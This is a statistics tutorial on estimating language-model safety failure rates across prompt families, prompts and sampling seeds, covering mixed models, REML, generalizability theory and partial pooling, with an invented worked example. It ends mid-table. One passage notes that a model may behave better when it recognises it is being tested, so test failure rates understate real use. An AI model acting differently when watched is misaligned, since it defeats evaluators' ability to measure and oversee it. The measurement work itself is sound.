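# Partial pooling with random effects for estimating a model's safety failure rates across prompts, tasks and seeds

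## Safety failure rates and the clustered data behind them

Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating many related rates at once. It suits grouped data, such as patients in hospitals or pupils in schools, where each group alone is too small to give a reliable estimate. It estimates each group's rate by combining that group's data with data from all the other groups. It usually does this with a regression model that treats the differences between groups as random draws from a common distribution. Statisticians call these differences random effects, and they call a regression that contains them a mixed model.

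People who test language models for safety collect clustered data. They send a model hundreds of prompts, often including several variants of one dangerous request, repeat each prompt several times, and count the responses that break a rule. They use the count to estimate a safety failure rate, which is the probability that a response counts as harmful under a stated rule, for a stated set or population of prompts. The definition includes the rule and the prompts because changing either can change the rate substantially, even if the model stays the same.

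### From a response to a one or a zero

For every prompt the model writes a response. A judge, which may be a person, a word-matching program or another language model, then reads the prompt and response together and returns 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish this working judge from an ideal criterion that would apply the safety policy without error. If the judge catches a share TPR of the true failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless responses, then a true failure rate α appears, on average, as

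TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If a judge catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of harmless responses, a true failure rate of 10% is measured as 13.5%, which is tolerable, but a true rate of 0.1% is measured as about 5%, which is useless. More data will not correct this error. The measured rate also depends on the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that the harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3, one of the models tested, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of a single judge model's instructions.

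Evaluators who draw several responses per prompt can report either the share of responses that fail or the share of prompts that fail at least once in K tries, and these can be very different numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate, for one published attack, that a prompt with a 1% chance of failure per response has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 tries. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful prompts without any jailbreak and drew 50 responses to each at a very random setting. They found that 83% of the prompts failed at least once. An earlier study of the same prompts, with one response each and a different judge, had reported 31%.

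Published figures sometimes leave unclear whether failures were counted per prompt or per response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reports harmful responses in 4 cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of failing responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the per-response rate, which is closer to what users experience.

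### Families, prompts, tasks and seeds

A prompt family is a group of prompts that share a harm category, a template or a source request, such as twenty rewordings of one request for a phishing email. A benchmark can contain many small families. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, contains 10,709 culture-specific prompts derived from 1,452 "harm vectors", and prompts that share a vector are paraphrases of one another. A task is a broader unit with its own format and scoring, such as answering single questions, holding a long conversation or operating software tools.

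Below the prompt comes the sampling seed. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so one prompt sent twice can bring a refusal and then a compliant answer. A sampling seed is one such random draw of a response from a fixed model to a fixed prompt. (A training seed is different: it stands for the randomness of a whole training run, which yields a different model.)

In this invented example, an evaluation has one task, eight prompt families, five prompts per family and ten sampled responses per prompt. Each cell shows the number of failures among one prompt's ten responses.

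| Family | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Failures in 50 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4% |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6% |
| F | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10% |
| G | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18% |
| H | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 40% |

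The model failed in 40 of 400 responses, or 10%. But 27 of the 40 prompts never produced a failure, and two prompts in family H produced 17 of the 40 failures. The rate would be 13 of 40 prompts, or 32.5%, if we counted the prompts that produced at least one failure.

These data are nested because each response belongs to only one prompt and each prompt to only one family. Prompt 1 of family A and prompt 1 of family H share only their position in the table. If the evaluators sent the same 40 prompts to a second model, prompts and models would be crossed, because each model would receive every prompt.

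Real evaluations often have both nested and crossed groupings. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested how six language models respond to users in psychological distress, with and without delusional beliefs. They wrote 30 synthetic personas, had another model play each persona in 16-turn conversations, and had a judge model mark, turn by turn, whether the chatbot directed the user toward professional or social support. A failure here is a missing intervention in a crisis. Turns nest within conversations, and conversations nest within personas. Personas cross with chatbots, since all six models face the same 30, and with framing, since each persona appears in a delusional and a distress-only version. The paper describes the persona and conversation effects in its regression as crossed, although each conversation has just one persona. The fitted model is the same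 either way, as long as every conversation has its own label.

Crossing makes comparisons fairer. If a persona is unusually hard, it is hard for all six models, and much of that difficulty cancels when one model's results are subtracted from another's. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a similar design. It repeats the same prompts across input modes, search settings and runs, and includes a random effect for each prompt in its regressions to account for the repetition.

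### Why ten answers to one prompt are not ten pieces of evidence

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. For an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p), or 0.09 at a failure rate of 10%. The average of n independent outcomes has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. With 400 independent responses, the standard error would be √(0.09/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, would run from 7% to 13%.

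The table does not look like 400 independent responses with a common failure rate, though. If every response failed with probability 10% whatever the prompt, a prompt would have no failures in ten responses 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so about 14 of the 40 prompts would have no failures, but the table has 27 such prompts. Under the same assumption, the chance that a given prompt would fail all ten times would be one in ten billion.

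Prompts differ in how often they produce failures. Given a particular prompt, its ten responses are independent, like ten tosses of one biased coin, but they all share that prompt's failure rate. After the first five failures of the first prompt in family H, the next five therefore add very little to what we know about prompts in general.

One simple fix is to compute each prompt's failure rate and treat the 40 rates as the data. Their standard deviation is 0.216, so the standard error of their mean is 0.216/√40, or 3.4 percentage points, more than twice the naive standard error. The design effect is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the responses were independent. Here it is about 5.2, so the 400 responses carry roughly as much information about prompts in general as 77 independent ones.

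Kaur gives the standard approximation for the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation. This correlation is the share of the variance that lies between groups, which equals the correlation between two responses from the same group. Even a weak correlation raises the design effect substantially when groups are large. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25.

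*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, openly reports the clustering in its data, which is unusual. Its 8,830 responses come from only 350 prompts, with an intraclass correlation of 0.171. This gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample of about 1,716, so the published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. A paired test on the 350 prompts still clearly separates the three model generations, so the main comparison holds. In a crossed design like this one, where the models share prompts, the design effect for the overall average can overstate how much precision a comparison between models loses.

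Paraphrases of a prompt raise the same problem one level up. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes a strict approach and counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them as one cluster. In one measurement, this groups 670 judged responses into 52 clusters. Correcting for clustering mostly affects the uncertainty of an estimate and may barely change the estimate itself. When *CuRSE-Bench* averages its scores within clusters of related prompts, the gap it reports for culture-specific prompts moves only from 0.82 to 0.80.

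### One average, two targets

The uncertainty in the 10% figure also depends on what it is meant to estimate. It could be the failure rate on these exact 40 prompts, which is the rate we would approach by repeatedly sampling responses to them. It could also be the rate over a wider population of similar prompts, of which these 40 are a sample.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The same distinction applies to failures. An estimate of the generalized quantity needs a wider interval because it has to account for chance in which items were included in the set. NIST's announcement of the publication,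 *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

In the invented evaluation the point estimate is 10% throughout. The standard error is another matter:

| What the 10% estimates | What could have come out differently | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The rate on these 40 prompts | The sampled responses | 1.1 points |
| The rate over new prompts in the same eight families | Responses and prompts | 3.0 points |
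| The rate over new families as well | Responses, prompts and families | 4.8 points |

The 3.4-point standard error above ignores the family labels and falls in between. The naive standard error of 1.5 points is too large for the exact prompts and far too small for any wider population. Sampling enough responses to the same prompts would drive the standard error for those prompts to zero, but it soon stops helping much for the wider population. With unlimited responses to each of the 40 prompts, the 3.4 points would fall only to 3.2. An evaluator with budget left over should therefore write more prompts, preferably from more families.

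### The population behind red-team prompts

"Similar prompts" is rather hard to define. If a program fills templates at random from lists of harms and disguises, the population is concrete: every prompt the program could have produced. Red-teamers, the people who try to provoke harmful behavior on purpose, follow hunches, keep what works and drop what doesn't interest them. The most defensible population for their prompts is probably the set that the same people could equally well have written with the same brief, tools and time. This population is hypothetical, and it changes when the team changes.

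Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to specify a threat model before judging whether their prompts are representative. The threat model includes a goal distribution, which defines the harmful requests of interest and the weight of each. Prompts may not match that distribution. In the set of 160 mentioned earlier, ten prompts were meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A failure rate estimated from these ten generalizes, at best, to more prompts of the same mixed quality.

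Prompt selection can also favor one model over another. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected adversarial prompts from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refuse less often than the new one on this set, which OpenAI says is expected. The population is something like "attacks developed against earlier models", so a new model's advantage on it may not carry over to attacks developed against the new model.

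Neither target is the failure rate in deployment. In the same system card, OpenAI says that the error rates from another evaluation, which it built around cases that its existing models handled badly, do not represent average production traffic. Kaur shows how large the gap could be in principle. If a model fails only on a kind of prompt that the test almost never includes but users send constantly, the test can find no failures even though the deployed model fails nearly every time. Ruling this out requires an assumption that links the test prompts to real use, and collecting more test data cannot replace that assumption.

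Evaluators who want to estimate the failure rate in deployment need prompts that resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled real ChatGPT conversations uniformly and had a new model regenerate the next response. For behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts on the same categories. Some forecasts were still far off. One misbehavior was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 responses but occurred at a rate of 35.2. The method also can't estimate very rare failures, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

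Williams and colleagues also found that a detector model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its failure rate on tests will be lower than in real use, and regression on the test data alone cannot correct the difference.

### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

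Suppose the evaluators have settled on a population and want a failure rate for each family, perhaps to decide where to train the model further. With no pooling, they estimate each family's rate from its own 50 responses, which gives 0% for family A and 40% for family H. A true rate of zero is hard to believe. Even 50 independent responses without a failure would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, and family A's 50 responses come from only five prompts. The 40% depends heavily on family H's two worst prompts. Without them, the family would have 3 failures in 30 responses, or 10%, the same as the overall rate.

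With complete pooling, the evaluators ignore the families and give all eight the same estimated failure rate of 10%. That estimate is much steadier, but it is the same for A and H even though their rates appear to differ.

Partial pooling gives each family an estimate between its own rate and the average of all families. Family A's estimate rises from zero, and family H's falls from 40%. How far an estimate moves depends on how much the families' true rates seem to differ and on how much information the family's responses provide, so the estimate for a family with few prompts moves further than for one with many.

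## Splitting the variance with a linear mixed model

How far partial pooling should move a family's estimate depends on how much the families' true rates differ, and the observed rates overstate this. The observed rates of the eight families in the invented evaluation range from 0% to 40%, but they would have differed even if the true rates were all the same, because each family has only five prompts and prompts vary a lot. A linear mixed model separates the real differences from those due to chance. The same calculation produces the standard errors given earlier and helps evaluators decide whether to use their next thousand responses on new prompts or on repeats of the old ones.

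### The model and its assumptions

A linear mixed model writes each outcome y, the judge's 1 or 0, as a sum:

y = μ + T + F + P + E

Here μ is the average failure rate over the whole population of tasks, families and prompts. T is how far the response's task lies above or below μ, F is how far its family lies above or below the task's average, and P is how far its prompt lies above or below the family's average. The residual E is the difference between the 1 or 0 that one sampling seed produced and the prompt's failure rate.

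Take the second prompt of family H. If we accept the observed averages at face value, the overall rate is 0.10, the family lies 0.30 above it, and the prompt, with 7 failures in 10, lies another 0.30 above its family. A failing response to this prompt is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1, and a harmless one is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.70 = 0. (T is missing because the example has only one task, so the task's effect merges with μ.)

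The model is "mixed" because μ is a fixed constant while the other terms are random effects. Each random effect has a mean of zero and its own variance, written σ²(T), σ²(F), σ²(P) and σ²(E). These are the variance components, and the model assumes quite a lot about them:

- The tasks, families and prompts are random samples from the populations that the evaluators care about.
- The effects are independent of one another, so the total variance of y is simply the sum of the components.
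- Each component is the same everywhere. Prompts scatter as widely in family A as in family H, and seeds add as much noise to one prompt as to another.
- The effects add up on the scale of the failure rate itself, and each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

The invented data violate some of these assumptions. All five prompts in family A have a rate of zero, while those in family H range from 0% to 100%, and a residual that can take only two values for a given prompt is not Gaussian. These violations cause serious problems when failures are rare. However, splitting the variance doesn't require all of the assumptions. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, sets up the same kind of model with effects that are merely uncorrelated and assumes no particular distribution.

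Caching can also make repeated responses dependent. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked language models to judge the same answers three times, but the service that relayed the requests had stored the first replies and initially returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeats. This made the residual variance look like zero.

Tasks often shouldn't be treated as random effects. An evaluation may have only two or three, which the evaluators chose deliberately, and three values give only a very rough estimate of a population's spread. In a simulated example from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), the variance between three language models used as raters was estimated at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The usual remedy is to give each task its own fixed constant and make no claim about tasks outside the set.

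### Analysis of variance on the 400 responses

Analysis of variance is the oldest way to estimate the components, and it starts from squared deviations from the mean. Each of the 40 failures is 0.9 from the mean of 0.1, and each of the other 360 responses is 0.1 from it, so the total sum of squares is 40 × 0.81 + 360 × 0.01 = 36. This total splits exactly into one part for each level.

Families account for 6.4, which is the sum over families of the squared distance between the family's rate and 10%, multiplied by its 50 responses. Family H contributes 4.5 of that. Prompts account for 11.8, which is the sum over prompts of the squared distance between the prompt's rate and its own family's rate, multiplied by its 10 responses. Prompts in family H contribute 7.4 of that. Seeds account for the remaining 17.8. A prompt with x failures in ten contributes x(10 − x)/10 to the seed part, so prompts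 that always fail or never fail contribute nothing.

To get each mean square, we divide the sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, which is the number of deviations that are free to vary. The eight families have 7 degrees of freedom because their deviations must sum to zero. The same constraint leaves 4 for the five prompts in each family, or 8 × 4 = 32 in total, and 9 for the ten responses to each of the 40 prompts, or 40 × 9 = 360 in total.

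| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What the mean square estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 6.4 | 7 | 0.914 | σ²(E) + 10σ²(P) + 50σ²(F) |
| Prompts within families | 11.8 | 32 | 0.369 | σ²(E) + 10σ²(P) |
| Seeds within prompts | 17.8 | 360 | 0.0494 | σ²(E) |

The last column is the key to the method. Prompt rates differ partly because the prompts differ and partly because each rate comes from only ten random responses, so the prompt mean square contains both components. The family mean square contains all three. Subtraction, starting from the bottom row, isolates each one:

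σ²(E) = 0.0494

σ²(P) = (0.369 − 0.0494)/10 = 0.0319

σ²(F) = (0.914 − 0.369)/50 = 0.0109

The total is 0.0923. Families account for 12% of it, prompts for 35% and seeds for 54% (the rounded figures add up to 101).

True family rates vary around the mean with a standard deviation of about 10 points, and prompts vary around their family's rate with a standard deviation of about 18. The eight observed family rates have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so about 40% of the variance among them comes from which prompts and responses the evaluators happened to draw.

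The components also give the intraclass correlations. Two responses to the same prompt share F and P, so their correlation is (0.0109 + 0.0319)/0.0923 = 0.46. Two responses to different prompts in one family share only F, so their correlation is 0.0109/0.0923 = 0.12.

### Restricted maximum likelihood

The subtraction works neatly because every family has five prompts and every prompt has ten responses. In real evaluations, some responses are lost to time-outs and unreadable verdicts, and families differ in size, so most analysts fit the model by likelihood. Maximum likelihood finds the values of μ and the variance components that make the observed data most probable, assuming Gaussian effects.

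Plain maximum likelihood underestimates the variance components on average. It treats the estimated mean as the true mean, but the estimated mean is fitted to the data, so the families usually scatter less around it than around the true mean. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 in an ordinary sample variance is the same mistake. In the running example, maximum likelihood divides the family sum of squares by 8 instead of 7, which lowers the family component from 0.0109 to 0.0086. The error is larger when there are fewer groups. Corbeil and Searle (1976), in *Restricted Maximum Likelihood (REML) Estimation of Variance Components in the Mixed Model*, analyzed a small data set in which one random factor had only two levels. Maximum likelihood gave a ratio of that factor's variance to the residual variance of 10.8, about half the 21.6 from analysis of variance.

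Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) removes the problem by maximizing the likelihood of contrasts instead of the original observations. Contrasts are combinations of the observations, such as differences from an average, chosen so that μ and any other fixed constants cancel out. Corbeil and Searle found that REML exactly reproduced the analysis-of-variance estimates in every balanced layout they checked, including a nested one like the running example, so REML would return the same three components here. Kishore found the same agreement, to three decimals, on 7,200 simulated ratings. Deleting 3% of those ratings at random changed no REML component by more than 0.001.

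*Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014) describes a widely used R package for such models. The user types the model as a formula, which for the running example is `y ~ 1 + (1 | family) + (1 | family:prompt)`. The first 1 stands for μ, and each bracketed term adds a random effect. It's worth checking which criterion a program uses, because MixedModels.jl, a similar Julia package described in *Mixed-model Log-likelihood Evaluation Via a Blocked Cholesky Factorization* (2025), uses plain maximum likelihood unless the user asks for REML.

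### Negative and zero components

Estimating a variance from the difference between two mean squares can give a negative number, even though a variance can't be negative. If the evaluators had tested only families A to F, the family mean square would have been 0.0753 and the prompt mean square 0.0800, so the estimated family component would have been (0.0753 − 0.0800)/50, or about −0.0001.

The estimate is negative because the six family rates, from 0% to 10%, differ slightly less than we would expect by chance given the scatter of prompts within families, not because of an arithmetic error. If family labels meant nothing, both mean squares would estimate the same quantity, and the family mean square would be smaller about half the time. Negative estimates are therefore common when the true component is small and there are few groups. *Negative Variance Component Estimates*, a page in the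 documentation for SAS statistical software, adds that outliers can also produce them.

Likelihood methods restrict variance estimates to zero or more, so they return exactly zero in such cases. *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components* (Thompson, 1962) gives a simple rule for nested data that leads to the same kind of answer, which is to merge a mean square with the one below it in the hierarchy when the upper one is smaller. For families A to F, this means adding the family and prompt sums of squares, dividing by their 29 combined degrees of freedom, and estimating a single prompt component from the result.

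An estimate of zero is weak evidence that families don't differ. It also changes the rest of the fit, since the program in effect drops that level from the model. In an example from Corbeil and Searle, maximum likelihood set an interaction component to zero where analysis of variance had estimated 22, and they call the change "radical". In the invented data, the estimate depends heavily on family H. It is 0.0109 with all eight families, 0.0010 without H, and negative without G and H.

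### The same split from the law of total variance

The decomposition doesn't depend on the mixed model. The law of total variance, a basic identity of probability theory, says that for any outcome Y and any grouping D,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | D]) + E[Var(Y | D)].

The first term is the variance of the group averages, and the second is the average variance within groups. Applying the law of total variance to seeds within prompts and then to prompts within families gives the variance at each of the three levels, without assuming that anything is Gaussian.

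*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) derives its measure of prompt sensitivity in this way. Romanou and colleagues altered the wording of questions from standard benchmarks without changing the correct answers, for example by adding typos, putting quotation marks around the prompt or paraphrasing it. (A judge model checked 2,400 of the riskier alterations and found that only 5 had damaged the question.) The outcome is 1 for a correct answer. Each question corresponds to a prompt family, and its altered versions are the prompts in that family. The paper splits the variance into stable differences between questions and changes within a question when its wording changes, and shows that this split is equivalent to a random-effects analysis of variance with wordings nested in questions.

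For most of the open-weight models that Romanou and colleagues tested, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, wording accounted for about half of the variance. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025, the total variance was smaller, and wording accounted for more than a quarter of it. Wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, but differences between questions dominated on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models can already answer most of the questions on MMLU and GPQA correctly, so much of the remaining variance comes from sensitivity to how a question is worded.

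These shares are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question once. With one response per prompt, nobody can tell whether a prompt fails reliably or failed by chance, so the prompt component also includes the seed component. In the invented evaluation, prompts alone account for 35% of the variance, but prompts and seeds together account for 88%. Romanou and colleagues assume that run-to-run variation is small because they made the models' output nearly deterministic. This assumption may be optimistic for models run on a provider's servers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites measurements in which accuracy at the most deterministic setting still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

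Applying the law directly to a finite table also overstates the differences between families. If we divide the three sums of squares in the running example by 400, we get shares of 18%, 33% and 49% instead of 12%, 35% and 54%. The observed family rates depend partly on which prompts happened to be sampled, and the direct calculation counts that chance variation as a difference between families. The subtraction in the analysis of variance removes it. The correction would be small with about fifteen versions of each question, as in *Brittlebench*, but it matters with five prompts per family.

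### From components to the standard error of the average

The average of all 400 outcomes equals μ plus the average of 8 family effects, 40 prompt effects and 400 residuals. Since the effects are independent, their variances add. For J families with K prompts each and R responses per prompt,

Var(average) = σ²(F)/J + σ²(P)/(JK) + σ²(E)/(JKR).

In the running example, the variance of the average is 0.0109/8 + 0.0319/40 + 0.0494/400 = 0.00136 + 0.00080 + 0.00012 = 0.00229. Its square root is 0.048, so the 10% average has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. The naive standard error is 1.5 points. The design effect, which is the squared ratio of the two, is about 10, so the 400 responses give about as much precision as 40 independent ones.

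The intraclass correlations give the same figure. Each response has a correlation of 0.46 with the 9 other responses to its prompt, and of 0.12 with the 40 responses to other prompts in its family. The design effect is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.46 + 40 × 0.12, or about 10. This is the formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ with a second level of grouping added.

Dropping terms from the variance formula gives the narrower standard errors in the earlier table. Keeping only the seed term gives the 1.1 points for these exact prompts, and keeping the prompt and seed terms gives the 3.0 points for new prompts from the same families.

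A large variance component adds little to the variance of the average if the design averages over enough draws of it. Seeds account for 54% of the variance of a single response but only 5% of the variance of the average, because the average contains 400 seeds. Families account for 12% of the variance of a single response but 60% of the variance of the average, because there are only eight of them.

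A rough 95% interval of two standard errors on either side runs from about 0.4% to 19.6%. With only seven degrees of freedom for families, the multiplier should be about 2.4 instead of 2. The lower end then falls below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate and an early sign that Gaussian methods suit these data badly.

### Spending a response budget

Once the components are known, the variance formula predicts the standard error of an evaluation before it is run. The table applies the formula to several designs, assuming that new families and prompts come from the same populations as the old ones.

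| Families | Prompts per family | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 400 | 4.8 points |
| 8 | 5 | 20 | 800 | 4.7 points |
| 8 | 50 | 1 | 400 | 4.0 points |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | 400 | 2.4 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 1.5 points |

Doubling the seeds doubles the number of responses but cuts the variance by less than 3%. Spreading the original 400 responses over 40 families halves the standard error. With eight families, the standard error cannot fall below 3.7 points, because the term σ²(F)/8 does not depend on the number of prompts or seeds.

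The last row, with one response per prompt, is the best design if new prompts cost nothing. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) contains a short proof for two levels. With T responses in total and M per prompt, the variance of the average is (M × between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance)/T. Only the first term depends on M, so M = 1 gives the lowest variance whenever the between-prompt variance is above zero. However, one response per prompt leaves the prompt and seed components inseparable, so an evaluator who needs both could repeat a subset of the prompts.

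Prompts are rarely free. Someone has to write each one, check that it really asks for something harmful and perhaps test it. Let a new prompt cost c₁ before the model has answered it, and let each response, including the judge's verdict, cost c₂. A prompt with R responses then costs c₁ + c₂R, and a budget C buys C/(c₁ + c₂R) prompts. With the families fixed, the part of the variance that the evaluators can still influence is

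(c₁ + c₂R) × (σ²(P) + σ²(E)/R) / C.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves one term that grows with R, c₂σ²(P)R, and one that shrinks, c₁σ²(E)/R. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives the best number of responses per prompt:

R = √( (c₁/c₂) × σ²(E)/σ²(P) ).

With the running components, σ²(E)/σ²(P) is 1.55. If a new prompt costs as much as one response, the best number of responses per prompt, R, is 1.2, which in practice means 1. If it costs ten times as much, the best R is about 4. The ten responses per prompt in the invented evaluation would be ideal only if a prompt cost about 65 times as much as a response, which is quite possible. If an expert's prompt costs $10 and a judged response costs one cent, the formula gives 39 responses per prompt. The optimum is fairly flat, so using ten responses instead of 39 would raise this part of the variance by only 8%. The same argument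 one level up gives the best number of prompts per family, which is √(10 × 0.0319/0.0109), or about 5, when starting a new family costs ten times as much as adding a prompt to an old one.

Survey statisticians have used this rule for decades. In *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, Aliaga and Ren (2006) take it from a textbook by William Cochran and write it as √( (c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation. Their clusters are neighborhoods, and c₁ covers travel and listing the households. Across 48 surveys, the average ρ was 0.06, and at typical costs the best number of interviews per neighborhood was 18 to 20. Responses to the same prompt are much more alike than neighbors are. Within a family of the invented evaluation, ρ is 0.39, so a cost ratio of 20, typical of those surveys, would call for five or six responses per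 prompt.

Messing tested this kind of planning on real data from MMLU, which has an answer key, so the error of each estimate could be measured. At every budget tried, repeating every question three times with one wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of an allocation planned from estimated variance components. The planned allocation used new questions first, then added rewordings of the instructions once the pool of 200 questions ran out. At larger budgets, its error was about half that of asking each question once. Rewordings mattered little on this test, so most of the early gain came from not repeating questions.

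### Generalizability theory

This way of planning comes from educational testing. Classical test theory treats a student's score as a true score plus a single error term. Around 1960, Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and colleagues developed generalizability theory, which divides the error among its sources, such as the essay question, the examiner and the day. They gave the theory its standard form in their 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. According to Brennan, it grew out of Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance but uses it only to estimate the size of the variance components, rather than to test for significance.

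In this theory, each source of error is called a facet, and the work is divided into two studies. A G (generalizability) study collects data in which the facets vary and estimates the variance components. A D (decision) study uses those estimates to predict the error of other designs. Between the two, the investigator has to state the universe of generalization, which is the set of questions, examiners and so on over which the result should hold. In the running example, the sums of squares amount to a G study, and the table of designs is a D study.

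Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, illustrates the method with an invented writing test in which every student answers several essay prompts and several raters mark every essay. The variance between students is 0.25. Prompts differ in difficulty (0.06), and different students do well on different prompts (0.15). The corresponding variances for raters are only 0.02 and 0.04. A D study divides each component by the planned number of prompts or raters it involves, so 0.15 becomes 0.05 with three prompts. With three prompts and two raters, the standard error of a student's score is 0.35. Adding prompts reduces it faster than adding raters, and adding raters beyond three reduces it little.

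In this design, the 0.35 is the absolute error, which applies to the score itself. If the examiners only want to rank the students, they need the relative error, which is 0.30. It is smaller because a hard prompt lowers every student's score equally and so cancels out of the comparison. The same cancellation helps when two models receive the same safety prompts, but it is incomplete. Some prompts affect one model more than the other, and that variation remains in the error of the difference.

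Evaluators of language models have recently taken up the theory, often with models as the raters. In Kishore's simulation, three models scored 120 short texts under four wordings of the same instructions, five times each. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed almost perfectly, at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the scores that reflects real differences between texts. For a single run, it was only 0.74 when other models and wordings counted as equally acceptable. Five runs of the same model and wording raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

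Anand uses the same algebra to find a limit on what more test items can achieve. When judges differ in which AI systems they favor, their disagreement adds an error term that is divided by the number of judges, so adding items doesn't reduce it. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, a single judge drawn from a panel of six current models could not reach the conventional reliability of 0.8 with any number of items. The limit nearly vanished when judges compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one.

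A D study's predictions depend on how well the variance components are estimated. If the pilot for the invented evaluation had missed family H, its components would have predicted a standard error of 1.4 points for the design with 40 families, whereas the full data predict 2.4. Either set of components leads to the same recommendation of more families and fewer repeats, and Messing's simulations likewise suggest that such projections rank possible improvements reliably. The predicted size of the error is less reliable, particularly when one group of prompts produces half of the failures.

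## How partial pooling estimates each prompt family's failure rate

About 60% of the variance among the eight observed family rates reflects real differences, so partial pooling keeps 60% of each family's distance from the overall average. Family H's estimate moves from 40% to 28%, and family A's from 0% to 4%.

### The shrinkage factor

Let θ be a family's true failure rate, y its observed rate and μ the average over all families. The observed rate differs from θ by chance, with a sampling variance V. For K prompts with R responses each,

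V = σ²(P)/K + σ²(E)/(KR).

In the running example V is 0.0319/5 + 0.0494/50 = 0.0074, so a family's observed rate has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points.

Now take any estimate of the form μ + w(y − μ), where w is a weight between 0 and 1. No pooling means w = 1, and complete pooling means w = 0. The estimate can go wrong in two ways. It lets in the sampling error of y, multiplied by w, and it ignores part of the family's real distance from the average, multiplied by 1 − w. These two errors are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error is

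w²V + (1 − w)²σ²(F).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight, which is the shrinkage factor:

w = σ²(F) / (σ²(F) + V) = 0.0109 / (0.0109 + 0.0074) = 0.60.

The expected squared error per family is 0.0074 with no pooling, 0.0109 with complete pooling and 0.0044 with partial pooling at w = 0.60. Partial pooling therefore cuts the expected error by 40% compared with no pooling. A little shrinkage always helps on average, because lowering w from 1 to 0.9 removes 19% of the sampling variance and adds only 1% of the between-family variance. The added error grows faster as w falls further, and the total expected error is lowest at w = 0.60.

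| Family | Observed rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 4.0% |
| B | 0% | 4.0% |
| C | 2% | 5.2% |
| D | 4% | 6.4% |
| E | 6% | 7.6% |
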